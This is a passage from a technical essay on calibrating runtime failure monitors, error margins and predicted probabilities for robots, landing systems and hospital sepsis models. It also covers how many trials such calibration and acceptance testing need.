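| Random numbers | 55.3% | 25.7% |

A world model is a network that learns to predict what the robot's cameras and joint sensors will register next. The one tested here also estimates its own uncertainty, which rose before the robot dropped a cable. The autoencoder passed nearly as many good runs as the world model but missed more than half of the failures. Calibrating on successful runs did not prevent these misses.

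A valid 85% threshold should pass at least 85% of good runs on average, whatever the score, yet it passed only 55% when the scores were random numbers. Ward and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the small number of successful runs. They also acknowledge that their method violates the exchangeability assumption, and that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a change in the operator's behaviour could make the threshold wrong later. Seven good runs and nine failures are too few to establish a 95% rate, though their best score may well be as good as it looks.

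Some papers also leave out a small correction that the guarantee needs. With 20 successful runs and a 10% limit, it seems natural to put the threshold at the 18th-lowest score, because 18 is 90% of 20. But the new run makes 21, and it exceeds the 18th-lowest score with a probability of 3/21, or 14%. The correct threshold is the 19th-lowest, which gives 2/21, or just under 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected figure and says openly that its error level is therefore approximate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also sets its threshold at the plain 90% point. With hundreds of runs the difference is negligible. (Leaving out the correction can't fully explain Ward and colleagues' random score, since even the sixth-lowest of seven scores would give a false alarm rate of only 25%.)

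A team with both faulty and good runs can calculate a threshold from each and compare them. Suppose the 24 faults in the earlier example came from 200 trials, and the other 176 runs were good. To catch enough faults, the threshold can be at most 0.38. To limit false alarms to 5%, it must be at least the 169th-lowest score among the good runs. If that score is 0.33, a threshold of 0.38 meets both aims. If it is 0.60, no threshold meets both, and the team has to accept more misses, accept more false alarms, or find a score that better separates faults from good runs.

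For a system that carries people, I would first set a limit on missed failures and report the false alarm rate alongside it. A threshold set using only successful runs is useful for stopping a warehouse robot that behaves oddly, but it can't support a claim that the monitor catches 95% of failures.

### Choosing a score

Whether a workable threshold exists depends on the choice of score. Dario and colleagues distinguish monitors that check the operating conditions, those that look for unfamiliar inputs, and those that look for odd behaviour in the model itself. An autoencoder's reconstruction error, which measures how unfamiliar an input is, is easy to compute and needs no examples of failure. But a new context is unfamiliar almost by definition, so the error may be high even when the model works well.

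In one of Agia's simulations, two robots closed a box together. The engineers set alarm thresholds for three scores that compared the camera images with those from calibration. They used successful runs with familiar boxes and aimed for a false alarm rate of about 5%. On test boxes with sizes outside the training range, the robots still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three scores flagged every one of those successes, a false alarm rate of 100%.

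Agia's own score adds up how much the robot's plans change during a run. The robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. The score compares the movements they give for the same moments. A robot whose plans alternate between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right quickly builds up a high score. With the unfamiliar boxes, this score caught 99% of failures and flagged only 7% of successes.

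Such a score can miss failures when the model is consistently wrong. When robots failed without changing their plans, such as when they confidently put an object in the wrong place, the score detected only 44% of failures. Agia added a vision-language model to judge from video of the run whether the robot was making progress. Together they detected 93%, but the false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points. GPT-4o, one of the models used, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for an aircraft drifting off the centreline.

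A taxiing aircraft could use a similar check by comparing each position estimate with the previous one and with the aircraft's measured speed and heading. Estimates that jump about would raise the score, but the check would miss a constant error, such as always placing the centreline two metres too far left.

Landing images can be checked against the runway's known geometry. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) borrows the idea from satellite navigation, where receivers look for a satellite whose signal is inconsistent with the others. A network finds the four corners of the runway in the image and estimates an uncertainty for each. A program then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, and calculates where the corners would appear from there. If one corner is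 badly wrong, no position and orientation will fit all four, and large mismatches remain. The score is the sum of the squared mismatches, each scaled by its uncertainty.

This monitor's threshold comes from theory instead of trials. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation are six unknowns, leaving two degrees of freedom. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and of the stated sizes, the score follows a chi-squared distribution with those two degrees of freedom, so 5% of good images should score above 5.99.

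The threshold is reliable only if those assumptions hold. Valentin and colleagues found that their network was slightly overconfident and suggested increasing its predicted standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than predicted, a threshold of 5.99 gives an expected false alarm rate of about 12% instead of 5%.

In a test of the check, an artificial error of 184 metres in the position of the runway's far end produced scores clearly separate from the normal ones. That is a very large error, so the test doesn't show how well the check detects small ones. The check also gets weaker when the corner errors are correlated. If the network shifts all four corners in the same direction, a slightly different aircraft position may fit them with almost no mismatch.

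A team could keep this score and use Luo and colleagues' algorithm to set its threshold from recorded faults. The limit on missed faults would no longer depend on normal distributions or the network's uncertainty estimates, but correlated errors would still lower the threshold and cause false alarms.

It could also run several monitors and stop the aircraft when any of them raises an alarm. Adding a monitor can't increase misses, but it can increase false alarms. Two monitors that each have a 5% false alarm rate could interrupt as many as 10% of good runs.

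The team should choose its score before looking at the calibration faults. Trying 20 scores on the same 24 faults and keeping the one with the fewest false alarms uses the data twice, much like fine-tuning on the calibration runs. The team can avoid this by choosing the score with earlier data or a separate part of the trials.

### A margin around the runway

Zouzou and colleagues use the same ranking to set the error margins they add to their runway boxes. For each side of the box, they rank how many pixels the true runway extends past that side (negative if it ends inside) and take a value near the top as the margin.

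Their 70% target allows errors in 30% of cases. A box fails if any of its four sides fails, so they allowed each side a quarter of that, or 7.5%. The total could not exceed 30%, even if no two sides ever failed on the same box. With 99 calibration images, for instance, the margin for the left side would be the 93rd-smallest of its 99 numbers, because 92.5% of 100 is 92.5, which rounds up to 93.

The enlarged boxes enclosed the whole runway in 74% to 77% of test cases, depending on the detector and the type of margin. The researchers attribute the excess over 70% to the division by four, which is cautious because one bad box often fails on several sides at once.

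The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of the box's size. For the first detector, the fixed margins averaged about 12 pixels on the left, 6 at the top and 9 on each of the other sides. Percentage margins were larger, averaging about 12 pixels per side, but they lowered the detector's ordinary overlap score only from 96.9% to 96.2%, while fixed margins lowered it to 92.7%. This is probably because ten extra pixels hardly matter when the runway fills the image but can make the box far too large for a distant runway only a few pixels wide.

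A 30% error rate is far too high for landing an aircraft. Lowering it to 5% would allow each of the box's four sides an error rate of only 1.25%, which requires at least 79 calibration images and produces bigger boxes. The team could avoid splitting the error rate among the sides by ranking the images by their largest overshoot on any side and using the resulting threshold as the margin on every side. This needs only 19 images for a 5% error rate, but the sides that were already accurate would get more room than they need.

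No margin helps when the detector overlooks the runway, because there is no box to enlarge. The system needs an alarm for that.

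## Correcting a model's stated probabilities at a new site

Alarm thresholds and box margins depend only on how the scores rank, so they can be set without knowing whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance. Other decisions depend on the probability itself. A rescue robot might cross a patch of ground only if its classifier gives at least a 90% probability of gravel, and a doctor might order blood tests when a patient's risk of infection passes 15%. If the probabilities are too high or too low at a new site, these decisions can be wrong even if the model ranks every case correctly.

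### Checking a stated 90%

A network's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label. If its probabilities are accurate, about nine in ten of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. A single image can't show whether this is true, so engineers use a reliability table to check many images across the whole range of confidence. They sort their trial images into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels. The figures below are invented examples for 100 images from a new site.

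| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 61% | 11 (55%) | 6 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 81% | 21 (70%) | 11 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 42 (84%) | 12 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |share correct − average confidence|

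For this table it is 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.5 × 12 = 10.5 percentage points.

A hundred images are too few for that figure to be reliable. In the lowest bin, 11 correct labels out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 32% to 77%, so the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. Chance also pushes the total upward because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, which keeps gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. A perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences would still have an ECE of about 4.5 points on a typical set of 100 images. Using more bins makes this worse because each bin holds fewer images.

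Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn about the ECE's bins and about small test sets. They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, which needs no bins. Unlike the ECE, it penalizes a model that always states the average. If 20% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 20% risk scores 0.16, while perfect predictions score 0.

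### Four corrections

The usual corrections adjust the log odds of a probability, logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In the table, *p* is the model's probability that something is true and *q* is the corrected probability.

| Correction | Formula | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | logit(*q*) = logit(*p*) + *a* | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | logit(*q*) = logit(*p*) / *T* | 1 |
| Intercept and slope | logit(*q*) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*) | 2 |
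| Free-form curve | *q* = *f*(*p*), where *f* never decreases | Up to one per case |

The intercept shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Temperature scaling moves every probability towards 50% if *T* is above 1 and away from it if *T* is below 1. With more than two classes, it divides the network's raw output for each class, *z*, by *T*, and the softmax function then turns the results into probabilities, *q* = softmax(*z*/*T*). Engineers choose the intercept shift or *T* that makes the recorded outcomes most probable.

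Suppose a hospital adopts a risk model that predicts an average risk of 10%, but 20 of the first 100 patients have the event. Doubling every prediction would fix the average but turn a 60% risk into 120%. Shifting the intercept on the log-odds scale avoids this because it multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which keeps every risk below 100%. If every patient had a predicted risk of 10%, the odds would have to rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25.

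In practice, predictions vary between patients. Suppose 60 of the patients had a predicted risk of 4%, 30 had 12% and 10 had 40%, so that the average is again 10%. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 would now raise the average to only 18%, so the fitted factor needed to reach 20% is about 2.59 (*a* = 0.95). A temperature of 1.74 also gives an average of 20%, but it distributes the risk differently among the patients.

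| Original risk | Patients | After intercept shift | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60 | 10% (5.8 expected cases) | 14% (8.3) |
| 12% | 30 | 26% (7.8) | 24% (7.2) |
| 40% | 10 | 63% (6.3) | 44% (4.4) |

The two corrections differ by only two or three expected cases in the top and bottom rows, so 100 patients are too few to show which is right. The team has to choose partly by asking what changed. If the only change is that the disease is more common at the new site (a label shift, as with the pedestrians abroad), Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, and the intercept shift is exactly the right correction. Temperature scaling would be a strange choice here, because it would lower a 60% risk to 56% at a hospital with twice as many cases. It suits a network whose confidence is too extreme in both directions.

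Fitting an intercept and a slope together covers both possibilities, but makes the result less certain. For a patient whose original predicted risk was 40%, the 95% range for the corrected risk, based on these 100 patients, is about 50% to 75% when only the intercept is fitted and about 36% to 84% when both the intercept and the slope are. The narrower range is trustworthy only if the model spreads its risks correctly at the new site.

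A free-form curve is even less certain, because each part of it depends on the few cases nearby. The usual version, isotonic regression, sorts the cases by stated probability and starts from their outcomes, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. For six cases, the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, so the curve would give future patients at the top of the range a 100% risk based on two cases. With thousands of cases, the curve can follow a pattern that no straight line fits, but dozens of cases can usually support only a correction with one adjustable number.

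### An image classifier inside a robot

Temperature scaling works well as long as the images don't change. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports results for four networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One temperature per network cut the ECE from 3.5–4.6 points to 1.1–1.8 points.

A temperature fitted on old data corrects the network's overconfidence on those data. Suppose a two-class network is 97% confident in its original building and right 90% of the time. A temperature of 1.58 lowers the 97% to 90%. In a new building, the same network is 95% confident but right only 75% of the time. The old temperature lowers the 95% to about 87%, which is still 12 points too high.

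Ovadia and colleagues documented this kind of failure in 2019. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy partly holds up. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that a temperature tuned on labelled data from the old setting often fails to transfer, and that choosing a suitable fixed temperature requires labelled data from the new setting. Calibration trials at the new site provide that data.

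A more flexible correction doesn't help if it is still fitted on the original data. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) shows that, for networks that classify linked items, fitting a separate correction for each item on the original data fails in the same direction as using a single temperature.

Roschewitz and colleagues looked for corrections that work in a new setting without data from it. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including wildlife photographs from new places and medical scans from different machines. For a single model, the most reliable correction was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. Plain temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a method designed for distribution shift. This is probably because no label is right for a texture, so the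 pictures raise the temperature and make the network less confident on all images. That would also explain why calibration on the original kind of data often got worse. A robot team with no labelled images from its new site could try this method, but it can't measure how overconfident the network is there.

They also found that classifiers built on large pre-trained vision models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, but that correction still improved them.

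*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can respond differently to the same correction. The researchers tested two search-and-rescue vision models on 52 computer-generated images of a disaster arena and 72 photographs of a physical copy of it. One model classifies small square patches as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other labels individual pixels, but only where its confidence passes a cut-off. The researchers fitted every correction on separate simulated images and applied it unchanged to the photographs. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

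| Model and images | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch classifier, simulated | 38.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Patch classifier, real | 40.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Pixel labeller, simulated | 44.8 | 20.1 | 30.1 |
| Pixel labeller, real | 3.5 | 64.2 | 24.8 |

The patch classifier was overconfident by a similar amount in both settings, so the corrections carried over. On the photographs, the single temperature did about as well as the free-form curves.

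The same approach made the pixel labeller's stated confidence much less accurate. In simulation, only 54% of its scored labels were correct, so the fit produced a very high temperature of about 19. On the photographs, 98.5% of the scored labels were correct, but the temperature lowered the model's confidence from nearly 100% to roughly 34%. Testing the correction on a few labelled photographs before using it would have revealed the problem.

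The uncorrected error of 3.5 also covers only the small, easy part of each scene that the model labelled. Argüello Ron and colleagues found that this part fell from 6.0% of pixels in simulation to 1.0% in the photographs, so a robot relying on the model would have no label for 99% of its camera image. Any team can check for this problem by recording what share of inputs produce no output and reporting it beside the ECE.

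The photographs yielded 11,413 patches, but patches from one photograph, like camera frames from one run, aren't separate trials. Treating every patch as independent made the patch classifier's small rise in ECE look statistically significant, but when the researchers resampled whole photographs, the interval for the rise became about three times as wide and included zero.

### A sepsis model moved between hospitals

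Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the American medical-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

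The researchers judged the sepsis model's calibration poor, but its ranking of patients was a more basic problem. They measured ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. The model's AUC was 0.63, and random scoring would give 0.5. Shifting the intercept or applying a temperature doesn't change the order of the patients, so neither can raise the AUC.

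*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies of Epic's sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the gap to different definitions of when sepsis begins and criticized Epic's reliance on billing codes.

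Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each fine-tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version in all four systems.

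Even after fine-tuning, the same alert threshold caught different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% if it had used Emory's threshold.

Like the unlabelled pixels, some sepsis cases are missing from this study's results. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share of sepsis cases the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

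The hospitals were also acting on the alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using scores that the software recorded but did not show to staff, which is close to a calibration trial. This evaluation covered 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston and used the second version of the model without local fine-tuning.

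Their results show why a hospital has to define the event before it can correct a probability. Epic's score isn't a probability. Sepsis occurred in 14.5% of hospitalizations with a score of 25 or more, but only about 4% of individual predictions of 25 or more were followed by sepsis within eight hours. A doctor at the bedside probably wants the second figure. The AUC also differed, at 0.86 per hospitalization and 0.62 per prediction.

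Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained model on 198,494 patient encounters and found that its performance varied substantially across three common definitions of sepsis.

In 2004, Ewout Steyerberg and colleagues compared corrected and refitted models on the same patients, which none of the studies above did. They took a published model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack and updated it for patients from another trial, using samples of 200 to 10,000. They either corrected the intercept or slope, or re-estimated some or all of the model's coefficients, then tested the updated models on other patients. The simple corrections were preferable unless the sample was large. Even then, re-estimation worked best when they pulled the new coefficients towards the values from the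 simple correction.

That model was a small logistic regression. Epic's second version uses 66 features, so refitting it probably needs even more data. A hospital with a few hundred patients should therefore start with an intercept shift if the model already ranks patients well.

### Errors that the average hides

A correction can make a model's probabilities right on average while leaving every individual probability wrong. Suppose a robot spends half its time in bright corridors and half in a dark warehouse, and its network is always 90% confident. The network is right 95% of the time in the corridors and 65% in the warehouse, or 80% overall. A temperature of 1.58 lowers its confidence to 80% (with two classes), which reduces the ECE to zero. But the network is now 15 points underconfident in the corridors and 15 points overconfident in the warehouse.

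Tuttle and colleagues' figures suggest a similar problem with age. At the threshold of 25, the model flagged 32% of patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis, but under 1% of those younger than 34. It caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group and 35% in the younger. Among flagged patients, 14% of the older group and 23% of the younger group had sepsis, so a single correction would probably overstate the risk for older patients relative to younger ones. The estimate for younger patients is uncertain because it is based on about 19 detected cases.

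Correcting each group separately works if the groups are known in advance and have enough cases. In the example of 100 patients, the fitted odds factor could plausibly be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.7. With only a quarter of those patients, it could be off by almost a factor of three. As a compromise, the team can give each group its own intercept shift but pull it towards the overall one, most strongly for the smallest groups. The team also needs to know which groups differ. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* finds that separate corrections help only when the shift varies between cases, and that the signals tested for detecting such variation weren't informative enough.

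A correction that preserves the order of cases can't help a model that ranks them badly, as critics also point out, which is a good reason to check the AUC first. But a model can rank patients well and still give the wrong risks, and then the correction affects decisions. If doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 15%, the intercept shift in the worked example means they would also treat patients whose original risk was 12%.

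The same correction would not change which patients trigger alerts at a hospital that sets its threshold from local data to catch 60% of cases, because the threshold would move with the scores.

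## Working out how many trials are needed

An alarm threshold set from recorded faults depends on those faults alone, so a team has to plan its trials around the number of faults it expects to see. The more reliable the model, the more trials this takes. If the model has a fault in one trial out of 100, collecting 20 faults takes about 2,000 trials on average, and a team that wants a 95% chance of seeing at least 20 should plan for about 2,800.

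The team won't know the fault rate in the new context when it draws up the budget, and a short pilot can give only a rough estimate. Two faults in the first 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%, so collecting 20 faults could take anywhere from 300 runs to more than 8,000.

### Average and confidence guarantees

Suppose the team sets the threshold at the lowest score among its *M* recorded faults. The monitor then misses a new fault only if that fault scores lower than all of them. If the faults are exchangeable, this happens with probability 1/(*M* + 1), so keeping the miss rate at or below *r* requires at least 1/*r* − 1 faults, or 19 for a 5% limit. (Luo and colleagues' rule needs 20, because their proof rounds the miss rate up.) This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of faults that the trials might have produced.

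A confidence guarantee concerns the set that the trials did produce. To work it out, imagine ranking every fault that could ever occur in the new context by its score and giving each one a percentile. A recorded fault is equally likely to land at any percentile, and the monitor's true miss rate is the percentile of the lowest one. That rate exceeds *r* only if all *M* faults landed above *r*:

P(true miss rate > *r*) = (1 − *r*)^*M*

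With 19 faults and a 5% limit, this is 0.95^19, or 38%. So a team that exactly meets the average guarantee has a 38% chance of getting a monitor that misses more than 5% of faults. Reducing that chance to 5% takes at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) faults, which rounds up to 59.

| Limit on miss rate | Faults for average guarantee | Faults for 95% confidence | Runs for each, with one fault per 100 runs |
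|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 900 and 2,900 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1,900 and 5,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 9,900 and 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 99,900 and 299,500 |

The confidence guarantee needs about three times as many faults as the average guarantee, and a stronger assumption. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses the same condition on the number of trials and requires the scores to be independent draws from one distribution. The average guarantee requires only that the scores be exchangeable. The earlier trials strictly support only the average guarantee, because picking airports without repeats makes the scores exchangeable but not independent.

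The formula above is a special case of the beta distribution, which describes where the *k*-th lowest of *M* random percentiles falls. If the threshold is set at the *k*-th lowest fault score, the true miss rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *M* + 1 − *k*, and its average is *k*/(*M* + 1). For the lowest of 19 scores, the average is 5% but the median is 3.6%. Most sets of 19 faults therefore give a monitor that misses fewer than 5% of faults, but one set in 20 gives a monitor that misses more than 14.6%. The distribution is lopsided because the miss rate can't go below zero but can rise far above 5%.

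Collecting more faults than the minimum lets the team raise the threshold without losing confidence, which reduces false alarms. To be 95% confident of missing no more than 5% of faults, the team can set the threshold at the lowest fault score with 59 faults, the second-lowest with 93 and the fifth-lowest with 181. In the earlier bell-curve example, where the average scores of good and faulty outputs are two standard deviations apart, a monitor calibrated on 59 faults would typically flag about 61% of good outputs. With 181 faults it would flag about 48%, still well above the 36% possible if the team knew the exact 5% point.

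Ranking the scores takes 59 faults to give 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the number of faults grows with 1/ε², which would mean about 600 here. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed rate can stray from the true one. It is far too cautious for small miss rates because it has to allow for rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest. The choice is therefore between 19 faults without the confidence guarantee and 59 with it, and many teams could collect 59.

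The appropriate guarantee depends on who relies on it. An individual driver can rely on the average miss rate of 5%, because it already includes the risk that the calibration trials were unlucky. An operator with a large fleet uses the same threshold in every vehicle. If the fleet meets 1,000 faults a year and the threshold came from 19 trials, the expected number of misses could be anywhere from 3 to 146 a year (a 90% range), and it would stay at that level each year until someone recalibrated.

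A regulator has a similar problem. If 100 manufacturers each calibrated on 19 faults, about 38 of them would sell monitors that miss more than 5% of faults. Luo and colleagues suggest insurance as one way to reduce the risk of many failures at once. That is reasonable when a failure means a dropped parcel, but less so when it endangers passengers.

### How much calibrated margins vary in practice

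Every trial helps set an error margin, because each one produces an error that can be ranked. In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of trials affects such a margin. Their network predicts a car's drag coefficient from its shape, and calibration puts an interval around the prediction that should contain the true value 90% of the time. For each calibration set size, from 40 to 200 cars, they drew 500 random sets from a pool of 400 cars and checked the intervals on other cars from the pool.

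Average coverage was close to 90% at every calibration set size. The standard deviation of coverage fell only from 3.5 percentage points with 40 cars to 3.0 with 200, whereas the beta distribution predicts a fall from about 4.6 points to 2.1. Part of the difference comes from the check itself. When 200 cars were used for calibration, at most 200 were left for checking, and chance alone gives a check of that size a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. With small calibration sets, the spread was probably low because the method can widen the network's original interval but never narrow it, which limits how far coverage can fall.

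The effect of the extra data is clearer in the width of the interval, which averaged 0.035 (standard deviation 0.0048) with 40 cars and 0.032 (standard deviation 0.0019) with 200. A small calibration set is therefore likely to give a margin that is slightly too wide on average and that varies noticeably depending on which trials were used.

### Acceptance trials

After fixing the threshold, the team may want to test the complete system, including the alarm and the fallback, and count the runs that end badly. Every run in this acceptance trial counts, whether or not the model has a fault. If *n* independent runs all end well, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*. Twenty clean runs put it below 14%, 59 below 5% and 299 below 1%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a slightly weaker result for 20 successes in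 20 trials, a success rate of at least 83.2%, because it uses a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the permitted 5% error for the possibility that the true rate is above the interval.

A team can also run an acceptance trial of the monitor's miss rate, but only runs with new faults count, because a threshold set at the lowest calibration score always catches every calibration fault. To confirm a 5% limit with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch 59 new faults out of 59. Even a monitor that misses only 1% of faults would pass this test just 55% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number of faults needed to 93 and that monitor's chance of passing to 76%.

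The 59 calibration faults already support the same claim, so the extra trial is worthwhile mainly because it can reveal mistakes that would violate the mathematical assumptions, such as a bug in the alarm software or brakes that respond too slowly.

Restarting the 59 runs after a failure weakens the evidence from a later clean set. A system that fails in 5% of runs has a 4.8% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. If the team restarts after each failure, the chance of getting at least one clean set rises to 22% over five attempts and 39% over ten. Repairs between attempts don't remove the problem, because a repair may not lower the failure rate. A report of 59 clean runs should therefore include the number of earlier attempts and what the team changed after each.

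Checking the results along the way has a similar effect. Suppose the team will accept the system if it has no failures in 59 runs, and otherwise will keep testing and check again at 93, 124, 153 and 181 runs, allowing one more failure each time. Each check would be valid at 95% confidence if it were the only one, but together they give a system that fails in 5% of runs about a 12% chance of being accepted.

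Some methods let a team check the results after every run. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) does this with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the system fails in 5% of runs, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the gambler risks half the current money on each run, a clean run multiplies the money by 1.026 and a failure halves it. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. The team can reject the claim with 95% confidence as soon as the total reaches $20.

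With these stakes, that takes 116 runs if none fail, and each failure adds about 27 more. The fixed test needed only 59, so being able to check the results at any time roughly doubles the number of runs. Risking everything on each run would reduce the number to 59, but a single failure would then leave the gambler with nothing and end the test.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, recommends that a trial which stops early report this kind of running interval instead of one meant for a fixed number of runs. It also describes a way to save trials by grading each run instead of marking it pass or fail. In one comparison of two robot policies, it took 80 trials to establish a difference with pass-or-fail scores and 18 with continuous scores. A taxiing team could similarly record the largest centreline error in metres. This adds the assumption that the graded score reflects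 what matters for safety, and a lower average error doesn't rule out the occasional large one.

### Using simulation to save trials

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but their results differ from reality by an unknown amount. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) measures that difference with paired runs. A robot arm tries to pick up an object, and the researchers repeat the attempt in simulation with a model of the same object in the same place. They then estimate the real success rate using prediction-powered inference, which takes the average result of many simulated runs and adds the average difference (real minus simulated) from the pairs.

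Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 pairs of simulated and real runs, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. Subtracting this 8-point gap from 90% gives an estimated real success rate of 82%.

The correction removes the simulator's bias, but it is uncertain because it is estimated from few pairs. The method therefore helps only if the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores are equally variable, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

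Badithela and colleagues found this with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one robot policy, the correlation was 0.72. Adding simulations of up to 700 other objects to 60 pairs narrowed the interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16 and saved over 25% of the real trials. For another policy, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and simulation saved just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials. The robot, objects and simulator were the same, so a team can't assume that a simulator that helps under one set of conditions will help under another.

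The calculation also assumes that the extra simulated runs represent the same context as the real ones. In this experiment the extra objects came from a public library of 3D models, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real objects, so the assumption was only approximately true. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same estimator with simulated scenes made by 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a place from photographs. Scenes made this way could be easier to match to a particular site.

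Prediction-powered inference is better suited to estimating a success rate than to finding rare faults. If the real failure rate is 1%, there is a 55% chance that 60 pairs contain no real failure. In that case, the correction can't account for failures that happen only in reality.

Chen and Weng use simulators without pairing. Before each real run, simulators help set the imaginary gambler's stake, and the method gradually gives more weight to those that best predict the real results. Only the real runs count as evidence. A poor simulator leads to poor bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid as long as the real runs are independent draws from the new context. In tests on artificial data and recorded or live robot trials, the intervals were about 32% narrower than those of other methods with up to 30 runs, but only about 10% narrower with up to 10 runs.

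A team could also calibrate entirely in simulation. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, did this for test pilots, who fly aircraft before engineers fully know how they handle. The monitor has to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity. The researchers drew the aircraft's unknown properties at random from a plausible range, simulated a rudder manoeuvre, and repeated this until they had 50 unsafe flights, which they could not reasonably have collected with a real aircraft.

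The guarantee depends on the assumption that the real aircraft is another random draw from the simulated range. It doesn't hold if the aircraft's true properties lie outside that range, or in a part of it that the simulation rarely samples. The researchers tested the monitor on 500 further flights, and it met its limits on average, apart from a slight excess with one of the alternative scores, which they attribute to averaging. But those flights were also simulated, so they couldn't test the assumption.

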